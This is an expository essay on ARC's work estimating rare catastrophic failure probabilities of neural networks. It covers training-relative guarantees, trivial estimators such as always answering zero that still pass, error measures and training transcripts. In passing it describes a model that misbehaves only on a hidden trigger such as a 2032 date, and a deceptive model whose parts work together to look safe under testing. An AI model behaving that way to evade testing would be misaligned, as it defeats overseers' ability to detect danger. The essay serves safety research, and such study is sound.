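# Can an estimator of AI failure probability meet its guarantee just by rerunning training?

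## Rare failures, training transcripts and trivial guarantees

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a program, usually a neural network, produces an unwanted output that is too rare to appear in ordinary testing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mainly theoretical AI safety organisation, studies it as a way to find dangerous behaviour in an AI system before it causes harm. ARC has proposed accuracy standards for estimators, the algorithms that produce these probabilities. The standards apply only to networks from a known training process, and the estimator receives a record of that process to work from. The weakness of such a standard is that an estimator might meet it by rerunning the training, or by some equally uninformative trick, without telling its user anything new about the network.

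### The failure probability

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which appeared in 2024, poses the problem with an imaginary engineering assistant. The assistant is a model M whose behaviour depends on its weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a project description x, it proposes an action M(x). A second program, the catastrophe detector C, reads the action and returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it would not. The project descriptions come from a probability distribution D. The failure probability is then

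p(θ) = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for a random input x from D.

p(θ) is a property of one fixed set of weights, and it depends on both D and C. A different input distribution gives a different p(θ) for the same model, and a catastrophe that C misses does not count. By default, ARC pictures C as a trusted, weaker AI system that has extra time to examine each action and can question M about it. ARC concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a good enough detector and treats that as a separate problem. It also assumes that it is practical for developers to run C during training but not on every action after release, so they need an estimate.

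A very small p(θ) can still matter, mainly because the probability can rise a great deal when the inputs change, as Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work. He imagines a model that behaves well until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could forge newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Testers might do better with a distribution of articles in which names and other details vary at random, so that a few of the articles are convincing. The failure probability on that distribution would be above zero, though perhaps far too small for anyone to see a failure.

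### What testing can establish

The simplest estimator draws n independent inputs from D, runs the model on each and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^n. When the estimator finds none, setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, the bound is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

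A billion tests without a catastrophe show, with 95% confidence, that p(θ) is below about three in a billion. If the model then handles a trillion inputs from the same distribution, about 3,000 catastrophes would still be consistent with those test results. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten requires ten times as many tests.

Importance sampling improves on plain sampling, up to a point. It draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared this approach with methods that fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and estimate the rare event's probability from the tail. The models were small transformers of one, two and four layers. The stand-in for a catastrophe was the model ranking one particular token (a word or piece of a word)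 as the most likely to come next, an event with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for the event to turn up under plain sampling in most cases. Importance sampling performed best, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

Judging by the evidence from real language models, looking for failures still works better than reasoning about the model's internals. ARC's case for reasoning about internals rests on situations where nobody can find a failure. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit string. Finding an input that produces one chosen string is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling has no examples from which to estimate that string's probability. But if we treat the hash as random, we can estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without running the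 model.

Knowledge of a model's structure can help in a similar way in less extreme cases. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three conditions to hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. A training process that rewarded the combination could cause this, and a tester who examined each condition separately would not notice.

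### Why the origin of the weights matters

No efficient method is likely to give accurate estimates for every possible set of weights. A network can encode a logical formula and fail exactly on the inputs that satisfy it, so a method that could always tell a tiny failure probability from zero could also decide whether any given formula has a solution. ARC therefore calls accurate estimation at least NP-hard. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's overview of ARC's agenda, acknowledges a second obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that its code hides how it works. The same idea underlies an impossibility theorem about detecting backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has hidden behind a secret trigger.

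The appendix to ARC's 2024 post responds by weakening the requirement. Estimates don't need to be good for arbitrary weights, because a real model's weights were selected by a training process. ARC illustrates this with 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers up to three alternatives, such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". An assignment of true or false to all the variables satisfies the formula if at least one alternative in every clause holds. Suppose a model acts catastrophically exactly when its input is an assignment that satisfies a certain formula F. If inputs are uniformly random, the failure probability is the share of all assignments that satisfy F.

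A clause with three different variables rules out one of the eight ways to set them, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives a rough estimate for the whole formula, which is 7/8 raised to the number of clauses. ARC gives an example with three clauses and five variables, where 20 of the 32 assignments satisfy the formula. The true share is 0.625, and the independence estimate is 0.67.

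The estimate improves as it accounts for more of the formula's structure. Suppose that one variable appears in 20 clauses and that setting it to true satisfies all of them. Half of all assignments set it to true, and accounting for this raises the estimate about sevenfold. ARC describes two refinements of this kind, one that accounts for an overall imbalance between "true" and "false" in the formula and one that combines the imbalances of single variables by linear regression.

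How reliable the simple estimate is depends on how F was chosen. If F was chosen at random, (7/8)^C is exactly the average share of assignments that satisfy the possible formulas, and ARC considers it a reasonable answer even though nobody can feasibly tell whether this particular F has a solution. But if training selected F because many assignments satisfy it, the estimate is much too low.

An example with figures that are not ARC's shows the size of the error. For a random formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses, the estimated share of assignments that satisfy it is (7/8)^600, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵. There are only about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, so nearly every such formula has no solution. Suppose instead that the training process first picks an assignment and then writes only clauses which that assignment satisfies. The true share is then at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, roughly 50,000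 times the estimate. Someone with a record of the selection could read off the assignment and quickly check it, while someone with only the finished formula would have to search for a solution. An ordinary solver would find one quickly at this size, but the gap remains for formulas that defeat every solver.

ARC concludes from this contrast that at least one process using no more compute than training had the information needed for a better estimate, since training itself selected F. ARC calls this an "existence proof". It hopes to run a second process alongside training that starts with the estimate for a random model and revises it step by step, until the estimate reflects all the information that went into producing M. A good estimate would then need to reflect as much information as the training process used, but it wouldn't have to be exactly right.

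The existence proof shows that the information was present somewhere in a computation the size of training. That is less than the hope requires, because turning the information into a probability might take far more computation. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves performance, and it can strengthen a behaviour over millions of steps without ever calculating how often the behaviour will occur. ARC's current leadership acknowledges this gap. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the agenda as a bet that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and puts the odds at "less than 50-50".

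The 3-SAT example needs a small update. In 2024 most theorists assumed that solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, but in October 2026 AI systems at two companies refuted this. The algorithms in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and from OpenAI, the latter described by Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), even count the satisfying assignments, which is the calculation needed to find the failure probability. Their running time still grows faster than any polynomial, and whether a polynomial algorithm exists (the P versus NP question) remains open. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat existing solvers in practice. ARC's argument requires only that large formulas be out of practical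 reach, which is still the case.

### Records of training

An estimator that uses the history of the weights needs that history in some form, generally called a training transcript. ARC's texts do not sort transcripts into kinds, but three forms are worth separating because they differ greatly in size and in the work they leave to be done.

The most compact record of a training run is the code, the training data and the random seed (the string of random bits that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data), which together determine everything that happened. ARC's overview gives the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games with no training set, so a short program and a seed are enough, in principle, to specify the whole network. But someone has to run the program to recover any intermediate step. A series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals,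 takes more storage and shows how the weights changed, but not the steps between copies. A full trace holds every intermediate calculation. ARC assumes something close to this in one of its test problems, where an algorithm must read "the full transcript of SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the commonly used version of gradient descent) and produce an explanation of the trained network.

"Running training again" can mean either a replay or a fresh run. A replay uses the same code, data and seed, and reproduces the same weights. It gives the user no new information about the weights themselves, but it can regenerate the checkpoints or the full trace, using roughly as much compute as the original training. A fresh run uses a new seed and gives different weights, θ′, with their own failure probability, p(θ′). Many fresh runs show what the training process tends to produce. Suppose one seed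 in a hundred leads to a model that fails on 1% of inputs, and the other 99 lead to models that never fail. The average failure probability is then one in 10,000, but no model the process can produce has that value.

### Guarantees that promise nothing

A guarantee is vacuous if a method that gives no useful information about the model can meet it. The most common cause is a loose measure of error. For example, an estimator that ignores the model and always returns zero is off by less than one in a billion whenever the true failure probability is below one in a billion, and those are the cases people want an estimator for.

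ARC found another cause in its own work. In *Competing with sampling*, the estimator receives the weights and an explanation, π, which is a string about as long as the weights that describes their structure. The first version of the standard required an accurate estimate of a single number, the model's average output, so π could consist of that number and the estimator could copy it. ARC fixed this by giving the model an extra input, the context, and requiring the estimator to do well on average over random contexts. π is too short to list the answers for all of them, so it has to contain something more like an understanding of the network.

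That repair deals with an explanation that contains the answer, but it does not settle what happens when the estimator also has a transcript and plenty of time. For this setting, ARC has a version of its standard called a training-relative guarantee, under which the estimator must be accurate on average over the seeds for weights from a stated training process. The code, data and seed determine the weights and therefore p(θ), so the transcript mathematically determines the answer. Extracting that answer is difficult, and a guarantee that ignores the computation required may be very easy to meet. An estimator with enough computing power could replay the training, or train a hundred new models and report how they behave on average. It could also use the same computing power for plain sampling.

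Can an estimator meet a training-relative guarantee by methods like these, without learning anything useful about the network? If so, what limit on the estimator's compute, relative to the compute used in training, would exclude these methods but still allow informative ones? And what can a developer infer about the one set of weights it deploys from a guarantee about the average over many training runs?

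## A training-relative guarantee and the cheap estimators that satisfy it

ARC's most complete training-relative guarantee is a version of its matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that an estimator can reason from a network's structure, without extrapolating from test runs, and be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. In the original version, every network has a suitable explanation π, but there may be no practical way to find it. The "train and explain" version is relevant to retraining because it requires an algorithm to produce π using about as much computation as training.

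### The guarantee in full

M stands for the model and the catastrophe detector combined. M_θ(c, x) equals 1 if the model with weights θ causes a catastrophe on input x in context c, and 0 otherwise. Both c and x are uniformly random strings of bits. This setup still covers realistic inputs, because M can include a generative model that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals. The failure probability in context c, written p(θ, c), is the average of M_θ(c, x) over x with c held fixed, so each context has its own failure probability.

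ARC conjectures that every architecture M has an estimator G with the following property. For every training algorithm T there is an explaining algorithm E, with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)), such that for every ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. The average of (G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − p(T(s), c))² over random s and c is at most ε² times the average, over the same s and c, of Var_x[M_T(s)(c, x)].
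3. G is mechanistic.

T turns a random seed s into weights θ = T(s). The code and the data set are part of T. E takes the same seed and outputs the explanation π = E(s). Time(M_θ) is the time it takes to run the network once, and O(·) means "up to a constant factor". When the tolerance ε is smaller, G's estimate must be more accurate, but G is allowed more time to compute it. Var_x is the variance of the output over random inputs, which is p(1 − p) when the output is 0 or 1.

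With n = 1/ε², G may take about as long as n runs of the network, and its mean squared error must be at most the variance divided by n. Running the network on n random inputs and averaging the results gives exactly that mean squared error.

The order of the choices matters too. The same G has to work for every training process for its architecture. E can be tailored to T, so it can have the training code and data built in. But E outputs π before anyone picks c or ε, so a single explanation has to work for every context and every level of accuracy.

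Since E receives the seed and may run for as long as training did, it can replay the run and inspect every step. ARC intends something like this, since E is the second process ARC hopes to run alongside training. A replay is therefore allowed, but it achieves nothing by itself. The constant hidden in O(·) may also allow a few fresh runs. To satisfy the guarantee without learning anything useful, an estimator needs an empty or uninformative π and an answer that still meets the conditions.

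### Explanations that contain the answer

To keep the explanation π from simply stating the answer, ARC makes the context c random and limits the length of π. The limit also matters because ARC hopes to learn π alongside the weights θ, so each update to π should be as quick as an update to θ. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts because c could itself be a program for M to run, and no estimator could be expected to handle the worst possible program with an explanation written before anyone chose that program.

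How much the random context achieves depends on the number of contexts and on how much the answers differ between them. ARC does not discuss this dependence, but it follows from the conditions. If c is 30 bits long, there are about a billion contexts, and an explanation for a network with a trillion weights can store the answer for every one. Longer contexts prevent this, but π can still supply the average failure probability over all contexts, which G returns every time. The mean squared error is then the variance of p(θ, c) across contexts. Suppose a model fails on one input in 1,000 on average, and the rate in a typical context is 10% above or below that. The squared error is about 10⁻⁸. Condition 2 allows about 10⁻⁷ when n = 10,000, so returning the average meets the condition, and continues to do so until n reaches about 100,000.

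E could do better still by running the finished model on random inputs in many contexts and training a small network on the results to predict the failure rate from the context. The explanation π would be the small network's weights, and G would feed c into the network and report its output. This explanation is short and quick to use, and its estimate varies with the context. But it would be useless against a model that misbehaves only in a kind of context that E never tried.

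The numbered conditions allow E to work this way, since condition 3 applies only to G, but ARC plainly intends something stricter. It discusses what π may contain in an appendix, which argues that G should not have to be able to check that π is true, at least when E can observe the training. Suppose that T tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can detect this but cannot give a short proof of it, so π has to assert it and G has to accept it without proof. Checking such claims would multiply G's running time by |θ|, the length of the weights, which ARC does not expect to be feasible in practice.

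ARC concludes that π may include a lucky accident only if the training process selected for it. Including a failure rate that E measured by testing would usually break this rule. But the rule is part of ARC's commentary on the conjecture, and an estimator can break it while meeting all three conditions as written.

The problems that ARC has solved so far do not test the rule. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) treats a family of them, including random logical formulas and random matrices, in which M has no learned parameters. The random parameters are in the context c, and G needs no explanation, so there is nowhere to hide an answer.

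### Plain sampling

An estimator can also ignore π and use plain sampling, with n random inputs in context c. This takes n runs of the network, which condition 1 allows. Its mean squared error in each context is the variance divided by n, so it meets condition 2 with equality, provided that the average is also taken over G's random draws. It works for every architecture and training process, and E can output an empty string.

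Without condition 3, the train-and-explain conjecture would be true but worthless, because G could match sampling just by sampling, without using the training record or the network's structure. ARC added the condition for this reason, but acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the network's structure, while a sampler only infers that some reason for the average must exist.

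ARC illustrates the difference with a network that takes n-bit inputs (here n is the input length, not the number of tests). By a rough argument, the network's average output should be zero, but G then tries 100 inputs and gets the output 1 every time. A sampler would report an average of 1. ARC holds that a mechanistic estimator should report 100/2ⁿ, counting 1 for each input tried and keeping the earlier estimate of zero for the rest, since it has no structural evidence about them. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation for this, and G may report 1 only once it has that explanation.

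### Always answering zero

The same example points to a cheap method that the word "mechanistic" does not obviously exclude. An estimator that starts from zero and has no explanation will stay very close to zero, and for rare failures zero is good enough to pass. ARC's posts do not include the calculation, but it is short. Take one network in one context, with failure probability p > 0, and let G always answer zero. Its squared error is p², and condition 2 allows p(1 − p)/n. So zero passes when

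p² ≤ p(1 − p)/n.

Dividing by p and multiplying by n gives np ≤ 1 − p, which is the same as

p ≤ 1/(n + 1).

When p is below this threshold, n random tests would produce fewer than one failure on average. With n = 10,000, an estimator can return zero for every network that fails less often than about once in 10,001 inputs and still meet the guarantee. If the true probability is one in a million, the squared error of zero is 10⁻¹², and the guarantee allows about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times as much. Any estimate between zero and about 11 in a million would pass. An estimate of zero would therefore meet the guarantee for a model that will cause about 1,000 catastrophes over a billion inputs.

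Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison for sampling in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, noting that sampling with N inputs does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N. Sampling is therefore a very low standard at the small probabilities that developers most need to estimate.

Averaging over contexts makes the standard somewhat harder to meet. By the same algebra, an estimate of zero then passes only if the average of p², divided by the average of p, is at most 1/(n + 1). This ratio is large when failures are concentrated. For example, a model might fail on 1% of inputs in one context out of a million, and never in the others. Its overall failure rate is one in 100 million, but the ratio is 1%, so with n = 10,000 an estimate of zero misses the standard by a factor of about 100. A sampler given the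 bad context would see about 100 failures in its 10,000 tests, and G has to do as well as that sampler. If the same number of failures were spread evenly over all the contexts, zero would pass easily.

ARC also requires the conditions to hold for every ε, and always answering zero cannot satisfy that when p is positive. As n grows past 1/p, the allowance shrinks below p² and G has to produce a real estimate. By then, however, ordinary testing would probably have found a failure.

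Up to a constant factor, G can also satisfy the guarantee while reporting nothing about any probability below 1/n. Any deterministic estimator that meets the allowance for a single network can be changed to report zero whenever its estimate is below 1/n. If p is at most 1/(n + 1), the changed estimator still meets the allowance, as the calculation above shows. If p is larger, the original estimate can fall below 1/n only when p is less than about 2.6/n, and the new squared error is then at most about 2.6 times the allowance. G can offset this by running about 2.6 times as long, which the O(·) in condition 1 permits.

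### Why ARC expects more than a match

ARC wants an estimator that does better than sampling on the models people use, but it chose matching as the standard because it wants a claim that could hold for every network, including networks with no structure to exploit. If a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on every network, ARC expects it to do much better than sampling on highly structured ones, such as trained networks, at least when ε is not tiny.

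For the catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, an estimator that uses this structure needs about three million runs instead of 10¹⁸. But an estimate of zero would also satisfy the guarantee at three million runs, and would continue to satisfy it until n reached about 10¹⁸. The estimator's advantage comes entirely from structural knowledge, which condition 2 doesn't require G to have or use.

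ARC expects G to have this property because a deviation large enough for sampling to detect must have a cause. It gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, where a rough calculation gives an average output of 0.5 but the true average is about 0.49. A sampler can detect that difference with around 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs. The simplest estimation method multiplies probabilities as if every part were independent. For the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" this gives 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice. Given an explanation that identifies the reuse, G can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

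The other possible cause is chance. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits happen to give 1. The explanation should then include the fact that only ten bits matter, and G should use its runtime to check the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it can treat the rest as evenly split. ARC says this beats sampling, though not dramatically. On ARC's figures, treating the outputs as fair coin tosses, the expected squared error is 1/8,192 for G and 1/2,048 for a sampler with the same number of runs.

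This argument supports the claim that G can match sampling. The further claim, that G will outperform sampling on trained networks, needs more support. E writes π before ε is known, so the π that lets G match a large number of tests must be the same π it has when its budget allows only a few. That gives some reason to think that π will contain structure that is useful for very rare failures. But G also has to be able to use that structure with little computation, and the structure that explains failures common enough to show up in tests has to explain the rarer ones too. A hidden trigger with a separate mechanism might contribute nothing to any average that a feasible number of tests could measure, so an explanation could omit it and still pass at every practical value of n. The formal conjecture covers this case only by requiring accuracy for every ε, however small.

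ARC has more recently set a higher standard. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match or beat any other estimator if it is given the training trajectory, or whatever process selected the parameters. Their intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano goes further, writing that for all problems, mechanistic estimates should improve faster with added computation than estimates from the best empirical method.

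Requiring an estimator to compete with every other estimator would rule out the answer zero wherever a cleverer method, such as importance sampling, can detect the failure. This requirement would not help where every known method fails, and ARC's case for reasoning about internals rests largely on those situations. Both conjectures also assume that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. Christiano considers this very likely, citing mathematics and physics, where people have eventually understood nearly every surprising result. He is much less confident that finding the explanations is practical.

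### Choosing an error measure

The zero estimator passes because the squared difference between any two tiny probabilities is close to zero. A different measure of error could penalise a false zero, and the choice of measure also affects which other mistakes pass. The table compares four estimates for a failure whose true probability is one in a million, with n = 10,000. The figures follow from the definitions.

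| Estimate | Passes condition 2? | Relative error | Error in powers of ten | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 100% | infinite | infinite |
| 10⁻⁹ | yes | 99.9% | 3 | 992 |
| 10⁻⁵ | yes | 900% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10⁻³ | no | 99,900% | 3 | 5.9 |

Relative error is the size of the mistake divided by the true probability. An estimate of zero always has a relative error of 100%, so a limit of, say, 30% would exclude it. Wu and colleagues use a similar measure in their tests on rare events, dividing the typical error by the typical true probability. Their method stayed under 30% in randomly initialised networks, even for probabilities a hundred times below 1/N. But relative error is too lenient on underestimates for safety work. An underestimate can never have a relative error above 100%, however large the factor, while an overestimate by a factor of ten has a relative error of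 900%.

Logarithmic error is the number of powers of ten between the estimate and the truth. Underestimating and overestimating by a factor of 1,000 therefore give the same error, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite error.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, chose a different loss for the experiments on small transformers. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the Itakura–Saito loss is

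p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

It is zero when q = p and depends only on the ratio of the two. The term p/q penalises underestimates heavily. Reporting a thousandth of the true probability gives a loss of 992, while reporting a thousand times too much gives 5.9. Wu and Hilton wanted a measure sensitive across a wide range of probabilities, so that a method's results on the most common events would not dominate its score. They also wanted a proper scoring rule, which is a loss that an uncertain forecaster minimises by reporting the expected probability. Squared logarithmic error is not a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster thinks that p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹², the chance of failure on the next input is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Reporting that value minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss, but the expected squared logarithmic error is lowest at 10⁻⁸, which is about 5,000 times too low. In the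 experiments, however, both measures led to the same conclusions about the methods.

Neither logarithmic loss can simply replace squared error in ARC's guarantee. Plain sampling returns zero whenever it finds no failures, so its expected loss is infinite, and any estimator that always reports a fixed positive number would then "match sampling". Wu and Hilton faced this problem because many of their methods often returned zero. They passed each method's output x through the formula axᶜ + b, where b keeps the result above zero, and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. To guard against overfitting, they scored each of the 256 target tokens using a formula fitted to the other 255. They used the best constant estimate in place of plain sampling.

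The fitting relied on true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton had measured by running each model about four billion times. Nobody will have such measurements for the catastrophes the method is meant to catch. A guarantee would therefore have to drop the comparison with sampling and fix an absolute target in advance, such as an estimate within a factor of ten, which is a far stronger requirement. It would also need a special rule for networks that never fail, because at p = 0 relative error is undefined and both logarithmic losses are infinite.

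A better loss does not exclude every uninformative method. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the best constant answer is the average failure probability, and an estimator could approximate this average by training and testing new models.

### What "mechanistic" excludes

Since sampling meets conditions 1 and 2, the guarantee is only as strong as condition 3. Staff at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this condition in several ways during 2026. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of layered network, and stresses that it produces its estimate from the weights without ever running the model. A ban on running the model is easy to check, but it is too strict to be a definition, because in the example of the circuit with ten relevant bits, G has to work out the output for as many of the 1,024 combinations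 as it can.

ARC's June 2026 overview of its agenda allows such runs. Its author says he has no clear definition, but describes ARC's usual rule as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every object, not only the whole model. An estimator can't assume that average loss is low because loss was low on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 samples. It also can't treat the average of 100 samples from any complicated object it builds out of the model as that object's true average.

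The overview uses a problem from number theory to show how small the difference between a sampler and a mechanistic estimator can be. The task is to estimate the average of a function λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. A sampler computes λ for m random numbers and divides the total by m. A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that the values at different numbers are independent. It may then compute λ for the same m random numbers, differing from the sampler only in that it divides the total by 2³⁰. If m is 10,000 and the total is 100, the sampler's estimate is 0.01 and the mechanistic estimator's is about 9 × 10⁻⁸.

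Random choice is therefore allowed, and so is running the thing under study. ARC forbids a step of reasoning, and whether an estimator takes that step can depend on how its assumptions are read. Suppose π asserts that a network's outputs behave like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and that every bias was equally likely before testing. G can then use standard probability theory to deduce an answer from its tests. After 100 failures in 100 tests, the deduced failure probability is 101/102, almost exactly the sampler's answer. ARC would surely reject this as disguised sampling, but G has deduced its answer from a claim about the network, and ARC does not require G to verify such claims.

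At least one of ARC's own illustrations also breaks the rule. The calculation for the three one-in-a-million conditions uses about three million samples to measure how often each condition holds, so it relies on a component's observed behaviour. ARC adds that understanding the conditions themselves could improve the estimate, and the 2026 rule would require this.

The overview also gives a weaker description, that a mechanistic method should break a large and frightening object into simple pieces that cannot conspire with one another. In many of ARC's algorithms, the final estimate combines terms that a well-informed observer with limited computing power would have no reason to think correlated. This explains the rule's purpose, since the parts of a deceptive model work together to make it look safe under testing. But nobody could use the description to test an unfamiliar algorithm, because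 it relies on a judgement about what such an observer would think.

ARC makes an exception for real data, letting an estimator learn about the input distribution from samples, because no one can deduce facts such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. If the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, for example, G may estimate the mean from the data and then work out the network's average output mechanistically. The overview justifies the different treatment on the grounds that training has optimised the network's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nobody has optimised the parameters of nature in that way (data poisoning aside). The distinction is less clear when a trained generative model supplies the inputs. The formal statement counts that model as part of M, so G may not extrapolate from samples of its behaviour, even though the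 model stands in for data that G is allowed to sample.

Hilton has suggested that the matching sampling principle might supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their answers. It cannot yet do so, because the principle itself uses the word "mechanistic" without defining it. ARC holds that its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. That is probably true for an algorithm like the one for multilayer perceptrons, where a reader can inspect every step. It is much less reassuring for an estimator that relies on an explanation as long as the network and just as hard to read, because such an explanation could contain a table of test results or a learned predictor without anyone noticing.

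## What a transcript adds to the weights and what it costs to use

The failure probability p(θ) depends only on the weights, the catastrophe detector and the input distribution. If two training runs with different histories ended at the same weights, their models would fail equally often. With unlimited computing power, someone could calculate p(θ) by running the model and the detector on every possible input and adding up the probabilities of the inputs that fail. A transcript therefore adds no information about p(θ) beyond what the weights, detector and distribution already determine, but it can reduce the work of finding it.

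### Why a redundant record can still help

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the odd results that follow because classical theories of information ignore the computation needed to produce something. Shannon's theory measures how unpredictable a source is, and Kolmogorov's measures the length of the shortest program that prints a string. In both, a deterministic calculation can add almost no information to its input. AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level, yet by either measure its weights contain very little information, because a short program generates them.

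A pseudorandom generator shows what these measures miss. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. Someone with the seed can predict every bit, but without it, an observer with limited time can do almost no better than guess the next one. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so being given the seed would add nothing. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, an n-bit output contains almost n bits of unpredictability, even though only the seed was random.

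A training transcript could help an estimator in the way that a secret key helps detect a hidden backdoor. ARC hopes for something similar on a larger scale, with an observer that collects each fact as training adds it to the weights. But a transcript isn't guaranteed to help, because a history may add no information, just as a complete record of a series of coin tosses contains only the series itself.

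### The size and cost of each record

To see how much the forms of transcript differ, suppose a network has a billion weights and trains on 20 billion tokens, in 20,000 updates of a million tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ in all. A "state" in the table is everything needed to continue training from a given update. With Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, that means the weights and two running averages for each weight, or about 12 gigabytes.

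| Record | Approximate size | Work to recover one chosen state |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and seed | 80 gigabytes, nearly all of it data | up to a full training run |
| The same, plus 100 checkpoints | 1.3 terabytes | up to 1% of a training run |
| The same, plus every state | 240 terabytes | none |
| Full trace of every operation | 240 million terabytes | none |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking whether developers follow rules on large training runs, calls the second of these records a "training transcript", which contains the settings, the data and a series of weight snapshots. A checker can start from any snapshot and rerun only the segment that follows, rather than the whole run. The segments can also be rerun independently, so 100 machines could replay the whole run in about a hundredth of the time, though the total computation would be the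 same.

Some calculations need every training state, in reverse order. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes one such calculation, of how a small change in the training set-up, such as giving one example more weight, would alter the finished model. Storing every operation would take terabytes even for MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. The paper's algorithm, REPLAY, instead divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then divides each segment in the same way. For a run of u updates, it stores on the order of k·log_k(u) states and performs the training 1 + log_k(u) times. With 20,000 updates and k = 10, that is roughly 43 states and a little over five training runs.

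*GUILD* (2026) applies REPLAY to a system that learns from demonstrations, to find which demonstrations help it perform well in a new setting. A developer could not easily learn this from the weights alone. But the method needs a score that the developer can already measure. If testing has never produced a catastrophe, the measured failure rate stays at zero after any small change to the data, so the calculation cannot show which data affect it.

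### Why a full trace and a replay are equivalent

When training is deterministic, having the full trace and being allowed to replay training are equivalent up to a constant factor in running time. The trace has about as many entries as training had steps, so reading it takes about as long as training did. Suppose one training run takes time R, and an algorithm that reads the whole trace takes time A. A second algorithm could replay the run from the code, data and seed, record every step, and then do what the first one did. It would take A + R, which is at most about 2A, because reading the trace already takes about R. Conversely, an algorithm that has the full trace doesn't need to replay the run.

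ARC does not state this equivalence, but its problems fit it. In the train-and-explain conjecture, E gets only the seed but has enough time to replay training, while ARC's test problem with a two-layer network provides the full trace and requires a running time proportional to its length. The estimator therefore has nearly the same resources in both. Forbidding a replay is no use when the estimator has the full trace, because the trace already contains everything a replay would produce.

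The equivalence fails for an estimator that reads only a small part of the trace. With a budget of 1% of training compute, an estimator could look up a few million entries scattered through a stored trace, but it could not replay the run to regenerate them. Checkpoints reduce this gap but don't eliminate it. The argument also requires unlimited memory, because the second algorithm stores every step. An algorithm that reads the steps in order can discard each one after using it, but one that works backwards needs either enough memory to store them or the repeated runs of REPLAY.

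Another assumption is that training is deterministic. On real hardware, the same code, data and seed may give slightly different numbers each time. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) treats this noise as an extra random input, and accepts a segment as reproduced if the rerun ends close enough to the recorded checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved. Restarting from each checkpoint keeps the differences from accumulating over the whole run, which can otherwise make the replay effectively a fresh run with its own failure probability.

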